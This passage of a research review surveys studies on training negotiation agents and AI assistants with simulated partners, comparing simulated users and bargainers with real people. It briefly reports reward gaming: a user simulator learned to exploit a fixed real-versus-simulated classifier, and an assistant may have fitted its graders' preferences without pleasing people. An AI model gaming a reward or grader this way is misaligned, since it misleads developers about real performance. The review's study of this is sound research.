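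The same formula can explain why someone would choose no deal over a poor one. A person who gets 2 points while the agent gets 8 has a utility of $2-0.75\times6=-2.5$, which is worse than the 0 from walking away. In DealOrNoDeal, people have to guess the agent's score, so the agent's refusal to compromise may annoy them as much as the split itself.

The second remedy was to change the training partner. Some agents trained with the usual clone, and others with a frozen copy of an agent that had already learned to be selfish or fair. If a negotiation reached 20 messages, it counted as a failure and both sides scored 0. A selfish partner rarely gave in, so an agent that also refused to compromise often scored 0.

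Pairing each of the two rewards with each of the three partners produced six agents. The researchers recruited nearly 600 people through Prolific, and each person negotiated once with one agent. The average scores count negotiations without a deal as 0.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Clone (standard method) | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.8% |
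| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Clone | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.2% |

Both remedies helped. A fair reward cut failed negotiations from 19.8% to 5.2% with the usual clone as partner. A selfish partner cut them to 9.7% when the reward stayed selfish, but a fair partner did not help. People benefited most, since the agents' own scores did not differ significantly. The standard agent did well when it reached a deal, averaging 6.96 points, but it lost that advantage when people walked away.

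Chawla and colleagues consider the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner the best of the six, but its lead over the fair agents is less clear than its lead over the standard agent. That agent and its human partners together averaged 12.1 points, compared with 11.9 for the best fair agent and its partners, and each average has a standard error of more than 0.4. People were more satisfied with the fair agents as a group and liked them more, although this selfish agent came close.

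The selfish training partner was unrealistic. It made failure likely by refusing to compromise for 20 messages, whereas people's negotiations with the selfish agents averaged only six to nine. Yet training with it roughly halved the share of people who walked away. A synthetic partner can therefore be useful without behaving much like a person, provided that training with it penalizes the agent for the relevant mistakes.

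The researchers also tried to train an agent with partners of varied personalities, but training became unstable when the partner was not fixed. They suggest that the dialogues may be too short for an agent to work out what kind of partner it has.

### Two earlier tests with people

The benefit of a selfish partner did not appear in an earlier study, *Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018). Its players negotiated which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause helped or harmed each side by a different amount, and a player could gain at most 12 points. The players exchanged only lists of clauses, until one returned the other's list unchanged or they had made 30 offers.

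The researchers trained two agents together, each either selfish or prosocial, without human data or a frozen partner. A selfish agent earned whatever points it negotiated. A prosocial agent earned its points only if both sides gained and no other deal would have improved one side's score without lowering the other's. The researchers also built a fifth agent that switched between the other four agents' strategies.

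Thirty-eight colleagues then played three games with each agent, for a total of 114 per agent. The published percentages are consistent with only 94 to 103 games per agent, so some games seem to be missing. The scores below are fractions of the 12-point maximum.

| Agent | Trained with | Deals reached | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 74% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
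| Selfish | Prosocial agent | 72% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Prosocial | Selfish agent | 93% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial agent | 87% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Switching | All four agents | 88% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

As in the 2023 study, selfishness hurt the person far more than it helped the agent. But the selfish agents reached about the same share of deals whether they had trained with a selfish or a prosocial partner. Perhaps a selfish partner that is still learning gives in too often to teach the agent restraint. Sunder and colleagues found that when two selfish agents trained together, one ended up compromising.

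The incentives may have exaggerated people's readiness to refuse. Participants were told to maximise their scores but earned a reward for each game in which they outscored the agent. Someone heading for a 4–7 deal had nothing to gain from accepting it, since they would miss the reward either way.

The other study, *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021), returned to negotiating over books, hats and balls but replaced free text with simple moves, such as proposing a split, insisting on it or disagreeing. Agents trained with a frozen clone learned to keep repeating the same unfair proposal. The recordings contained little of this behaviour, so the clone had not learned how to respond and failed to discourage it.

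To fix this, the researchers kept updating the clone. Whenever the agent made moves to which the clone assigned low probability, an expert took over the clone's side and finished the negotiation. The researchers added these examples to the clone's training data and retrained it. The expert was another clone, trained on the full set of recordings, whereas the clone it corrected had started with a less varied selection.

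In tests with 101 people, the new agent was better than the other agents at balancing its own score against the chance of a deal. Every agent, including the expert, still scored lower on average than its human partners. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people were more aggressive than the full dataset suggested. They offer the plausible explanation that crowdworkers who recorded the original dialogues could save time by settling quickly.

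The expert might also have lost because it imitated people poorly. A perfect clone should do about as well as the people it copies, but an imperfect one may misjudge what an item is worth and accept a bad deal. One of the other agents in the study agreed to a split that gave it 0 points and the person 10. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the offers people made to the agents with the offers in the recordings.

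### Language models and statistical bargainers

Researchers can often build newer simulated bargainers without recorded negotiations. They can ask a language model to bargain or write a program that calculates the best offer. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds with 216 people.

Players traded coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values of 10 cents to a dollar for the other colours. A player who valued blue at 20 cents could profitably sell to one who valued it at 90. Each player made three proposals, and human players kept any increase in the value of their chips as a bonus. The researchers repeated the games with groups of language models and of statistical agents.

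The statistical agent starts with all the values the others might have and rules out those that conflict with their decisions. It then proposes the trade with the highest

$$\Pr(\text{someone accepts})\times(\text{own gain}).$$

An agent trained to bargain with copies of itself acts as if others will accept any trade that benefits them, even by a cent. Its copies do, but people may refuse a small gain if the proposer seems greedy.

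The table shows results for games with three colours. The last two columns cover accepted trades only.

| Players | Share of possible gains achieved | Chips given per chip received | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Statistical agents | 80% | 0.94 | $3.17 |

People and GPT-4o achieved similar total gains, so comparing those totals would not reveal how differently they traded. People usually swapped about one chip for one, while GPT-4o gave away nearly twice as many chips as it received. An agent that trained with GPT-4o might learn to expect generous proposals that few people would make.

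The study never mixed people with AI, so it does not show how either would respond to the other. The statistical agents' 80% is especially hard to generalize because their partners behaved exactly as the agents assumed. The language models date from 2024 and have long since been superseded.

Other comparisons also found that language models bargain unlike people. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of people negotiating over a house. The seller would accept as little as \$225,000, and the buyer would pay up to \$235,000. The typical human price was \$230,000, halfway between. When four small OpenAI models each played both sides, two typically settled on the seller's minimum. Changing who had the stronger bargaining position had little consistent effect on the models' prices.

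Understanding the other side better may not be enough to negotiate well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language models correctly worked out what their opponents wanted but often failed to use that knowledge. Their final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. However, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that, after training, a fairly small model earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 and coped with hostile personas. How well this carries over to people depends on whether they walk away in the same situations as the model's training partners.

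People may also leave because someone else has a better offer. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested this with software agents. An agent trained only in isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once rivals competed for the same customers.

### When people know the partner is an AI

Even a perfect model of how people bargain with each other could fail to predict how they bargain with an AI. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested this at the University of Osaka with GPT-5.4 and 78 participants, mostly students.

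In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, and the second could accept it or reject it and make a counteroffer. If the first player rejected the counteroffer, they could make one last offer. With each rejection, the value of a point fell by 40% for the first player and by 60% for the second. Without a deal, both got nothing.

One group bargained with other people. A second group bargained with the AI and knew that the AI's points went to nobody. In a third group, the AI's points could determine another participant's pay, and participants knew that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings in the same way.

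| Measure | Human partner | AI partner | AI partner whose points may pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered the AI less than they offered other people. The difference was still about 3.8 points after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and repeated offers by the same participant. On average, people did not offer the AI noticeably more when another person benefited from its points.

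People accepted unfair offers (below 50 of the 100 points) about equally often from a person and from an AI whose points went to nobody. They were much more likely to accept when refusing could cost another participant money. The AI's generous counteroffers, which averaged 58 or more points, may partly explain why few rounds with it failed.

Some people rejected the AI's offers even though they could not gain by it, which a simulated bargainer that only maximises its own score would not do. The AI almost always opened by offering 40 points. A second player who rejected this could get at most $0.4\times100=40$ points in the next stage, and only by leaving the AI with nothing. When nobody would receive the AI's points, people still rejected 18 of its 130 opening offers.

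GPT-5.4 opened with 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds, while people's offers varied widely. This complicates the comparison between human and AI offers. The researchers adjusted for the size of the offer, but the AI made few offers of any other size. GPT-5.4 would also make a poor training partner with these instructions, because an agent would hardly ever see a different opening.

### What a model of human pairs would get wrong

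Suppose researchers trained a bargaining AI with a clone fitted to the Osaka games between people. The clone's opening offers would be 3.5 points too high, a fairly small error. If the AI's points went to nobody, the clone's overall acceptance rate for unfair offers would be almost exactly right, and human data would be a reasonable starting point.

The clone would be less accurate if people knew that someone benefited from the AI's points. It would reject about 15% of unfair offers, while people rejected about 2%. At the average acceptance rate for unfair offers in the games between people, an offer of 40 would earn the first player about $0.853\times60=51$ points, assuming a rejection led to nothing. People accepted every opening offer of 50 or more, so an even split would earn 50, and the AI would have little reason to prefer the unfair offer. But people who knew that someone benefited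 from the AI's points accepted 97.6% of the time, so the same offer would earn 59 with them. The clone made the agent too demanding in DealOrNoDeal, but here it could make the agent more generous than its own interest requires.

Many commercial bargaining systems act for someone, but people might care less about a company's profits than about a fellow participant's pay. Adjusting the clone's behaviour by a fixed amount would therefore be risky. Earlier findings also differ. According to Fu and colleagues, Borthakur et al. (2025) found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person, and Erlei et al. (2022) found that many people preferred a human opponent even when it cost them money.

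Experience also changed how people bargained. In the last five rounds, they were more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI than from other people, a difference that does not show up in the averages over all ten rounds. Opening offers fell by about 0.9 points per round, or more than 8 points from the first round to the last. This drop is over twice the difference between human and AI opponents, so a clone that ignored experience could make larger errors than one that ignored who the opponent was.

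## Language models standing in for users of AI assistants

Someone who asks an AI assistant for help usually wants it to succeed, unlike a negotiator who wants a bigger share. A language model that simulates this person can still mislead researchers by making the assistant's job too easy. Real customers forget order numbers and give up after a second mistake, and an assistant trained only with patient, well-prepared customers may not cope with them.

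### How a language model plays a user

Researchers usually just give a language model a description of what the user wants and the conversation so far, then ask it to write the user's next message. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used a prompt of this kind. The model first summarises the assistant's latest answer and considers whether it solves the problem, then writes either a reply or a code that ends the conversation.

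The other approach is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. Suh and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Let $u_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$, $a_t$ the assistant's reply, and $z$ a short summary of what the user wanted. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(u_t\mid z,u_1,a_1,\dots,u_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

Training a language model to predict users' messages in recorded conversations is behavioural cloning, as in Overcooked, but with messages instead of moves. The model also learns when people end a conversation, because it has to predict a marker at the end of each one.

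To test an assistant, researchers let it talk to the simulator, then either check the outcome with a program or have another language model grade the conversation. In training, the grade becomes the reward, and the simulator usually stays frozen.

### The same tasks with people and simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared user simulators with people on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Its 165 tasks include changing a flight and returning a purchase. The agent, GPT-5.2 in this study, has to follow company rules and update a database, and a program checks whether the final database is correct.

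A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the same customers from the same written instructions, and compared these participants with 31 language models. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores:

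$$\text{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+E}{6}.$$

The four $D$ scores compare behaviour: style of communication, how users give information, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react to errors. Each averages the similarity of several measurements,

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times100,$$

where $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so their similarity on politeness is about 48.

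ECE measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulator is from its success rate with people, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. $E$ measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

Human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic: Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

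A single index can hide whether a simulator suits a particular use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, but its ECE was 0.081, the same as between groups of people. It would therefore be good for estimating how often the agent succeeds, even though it did not write like a customer. The behaviour scores also compare averages, so a simulator could match people's average behaviour without reproducing the differences between them.

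### Information, errors and feedback

The table compares people with GPT-4o, which the researchers used for many of their examples.

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later could not identify the order. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and specified which item to return and how to refund it. The task took eight turns with the person and three with GPT-4o.

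In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, then told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip.

The evidence about reactions to errors is weaker than the evidence about information. The researchers counted words such as "instead" or "unacceptable" in all messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. They also chose the example conversations to illustrate the differences, so the examples don't show how common such reactions are.

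Simulators also gave more favourable feedback than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and by 18% of the scale overall, but it was slightly less likely than people to say that the agent had completed the task.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and staying cooperative despite errors.

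Some of the difference may come from how people played their roles. A participant who misread the instructions could cause a wrong entry in the database even if the agent did everything they asked. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program recorded as failures. The researchers removed conversations with poor role-playing, which should reduce this problem, but people with a real purchase to return might still behave differently from people following a script.

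### Praise and promises

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found even larger differences in feedback when users asked for help with planning. In the study, 146 people held 2,124 conversations about trips, recipes, gifts or learning a skill, and language models played the user in another 1,856.

| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of user's message, in tokens | 37 | 178 |
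| Conversations with only positive feedback | 25% | 99.6% |
| Conversations with no feedback | 72% | 0.3% |
| User promises to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
| Polite tone | 5% | 99.8% |

People tended to work through a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once.

The two groups were otherwise similar. Most conversations covered the whole plan broadly before going into detail (94% with people and 84% with simulated users), though simulated users often skipped the details when choosing gifts. Nearly all the advice was useful to both groups.

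The comparison wasn't perfectly matched. People talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users talked to GPT models, whose replies were less than half as long. That could explain some of the difference in message length, but it hardly explains why the simulated users promised to follow the advice nearly every time.

*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) reports a similar lack of negative reactions among simulated users working with an assistant in a virtual world. Frustration or hostility appeared in 3.2% of human remarks (about five of 154) and 0.1% of simulated ones. The human rate is very uncertain because it rests on so few remarks. Simulated users also talked much more often than people, who mostly worked in silence, and this difference is clearer.

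An assistant that always hears praise can't use its partner's reactions to tell a good answer from a poor one. Real users often give neither praise nor criticism, and the balance between the two varies. Most of their feedback in the planning study was positive, but in WildChat, users criticised the assistant in about 14% of labelled turns and praised it in about 1%. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label these reactions in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*.

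### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Asking a simulator to behave realistically can make it worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, which brought it closer to people. But it also expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people and 7% before the change, and it showed no more emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

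Training a simulator on real conversations causes the opposite problem, in which it sounds natural but drifts off task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the simulator for communicating the whole request and for being misclassified as a real user by a classifier trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones. They kept retraining the classifier because the simulator quickly learned to exploit a fixed one.

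The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, produced a usable conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best previously released simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. To count as usable, a conversation had to cover at least 80% of the request, end properly, avoid basic faults such as repetition, and pass as human with at least one of three detectors. These figures measure resemblance to people. Gul and colleagues did not train an assistant with UserLM-2.0, so they did not test how useful it is as a training partner.

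### Training an assistant with different simulators

Suh and colleagues tested usefulness directly by training copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with four simulators. The simulators all used the same underlying model, and two other language models graded all the conversations in the same way. They then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users with a checklist for judging each answer.

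| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met | Win rate against original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real user's first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas such as an impatient user | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Giving the simulated users personas made little difference. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained without them, which could easily be chance. Using larger role-playing models to simulate users didn't produce significantly better assistants either, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

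WildBench's requests come from WildChat, the source of the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which gives that simulator an advantage. The researchers therefore also recruited 283 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with AI help. Each person took at least five turns, and at every turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred.

| Comparison | Win rate for first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
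|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play vs original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

In the human study, training with the more realistic, fine-tuned simulator produced an assistant that people preferred, while training with the role-playing simulator brought no detectable benefit. The study can't separate the effect of real opening messages from that of more realistic later messages, because conversations with the fine-tuned simulator began with a real user's message, whereas the role-playing simulator wrote its own openings. The WildBench results suggest that both contributed.

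People chose between replies and then continued from the one they preferred, so each assistant often had to pick up a conversation that the other had shaped. The study shows whose next reply people liked better, but not whether they would finish with a better blog post after working with one assistant throughout.

Training grades poorly predicted what people thought of the assistant. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that simulator, yet people liked it no better than the original. Its grade also rose from 60.9 to 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, which was not used in its training. So testing with a more realistic simulator would still have predicted an improvement that people didn't notice. The assistant may have adapted to the graders' preferences as well as to its simulated user.

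### Users who lose patience or leave

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated users that express anger, chat about unrelated subjects, send incomplete messages or ask for things the agent can't do. Across five agents and two sets of tasks, unrelated chat lowered success rates by an average of 29%. Anger lowered them by about 11%, partly because agents spent so many turns apologising.

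In simulation, a small agent trained on dialogues with only cooperative users succeeded in 78.8% of test conversations, averaged over cooperative users and the four difficult kinds. Adding difficult users to its training data raised the average to 86.9% without reducing its success with cooperative users. Nine people who judged realism preferred these simulated users to simply prompted ones about 70% of the time, but no real customers tested the agents.

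These difficult users complain but never leave early, because the program makes them communicate their whole request before the conversation can end and discards conversations in which they don't. Like the simulated users of Suh, Gul and their colleagues, they also start with a fixed goal, so none of them changes what they want halfway through.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were free to leave. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen cut conversations off partway through, had a language model write the customer's next message, and compared it with what the customer actually wrote. Another model rated both messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

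The simulated messages scored 0.09 points too high on average for customers who later paid and 0.40 too high for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, 13.5% of the simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones, so an agent trained with simulated customers might learn to push too hard.

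Chen's main measure, the difference between buyers and non-buyers, is harder to interpret. Suppose future buyers and future non-buyers are equally common and have had identical conversations so far, but the buyers' next message would be rated 3 and the non-buyers' 1. The conversation doesn't reveal which kind of customer is being simulated, so a perfect simulator would write each message half the time and average 2, a point too low for buyers and a point too high for non-buyers.

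Those errors would cancel out across all customers, but the errors Chen measured were positive for both groups, so the simulator did overstate interest. When Chen told it that it could be impatient or uninterested, its average error fell to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. Chen concludes that better instructions don't solve the problem. They may have helped more than that suggests, because even a perfect simulator could leave such a difference.

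### A realistic user and a useful training partner

How closely a simulator resembles people doesn't always predict how useful it is in training. UserLM-8B, an earlier model fine-tuned on WildChat users, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below the 69.5 scored by Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model told to play the customer. Yet in Suh and colleagues' study, the same kind of fine-tuning produced the best training partner. Much of this contrast probably comes from the difference in tasks, because a model trained on open-ended chat has trouble following a detailed customer service script. A simulator's score on one task is therefore a poor guide to choosing a training partner for another.

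Naous and colleagues also found that their more realistic simulators produced better assistants than prompted simulators did, but they measured this on WildBench, without new human users. A direct test would take simulators that score high and low on the index for the same task, train a separate assistant with each, and then have people work with the assistants.

A simulator can also help people without being very realistic. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, taught an assistant to ask better questions before it creates an image. Their program takes a long description of an image, hides some of the details and turns the rest into a short request. A simulated user knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks, and some simulated users run out of patience. The reward is the share of the hidden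 information that the assistant recovers,

$$u=\frac{\sum_{i\in H}w_i\chi_i}{\sum_{i\in H}w_i},$$

where $H$ is the set of hidden details, $w_i$ is the importance of detail $i$, and $\chi_i$ is 1 if the assistant's final description includes it and 0 otherwise. If the hidden details are a red car with importance 0.8 and a cloudy sky with importance 0.2, asking about the car earns four times as much. An assistant whose partner may soon stop answering therefore has a reason to ask about the car first.

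Seventy-six people then used the assistant in 456 sessions to try to reproduce reference images. The trained assistant helped them match the images significantly better than the original did, with fewer questions and in less time. Its training used no recordings of people talking to an assistant.

The simulator may have worked because its reward came from checking the answer against details it had hidden itself, whereas Suh and colleagues' graders had to judge how good a conversation was. The human test also suited the simulator, because people had a reference image and could answer precise questions about it. Someone with only a vague idea of the picture they want would find such questions harder to answer, and might change their mind after seeing the first attempt.
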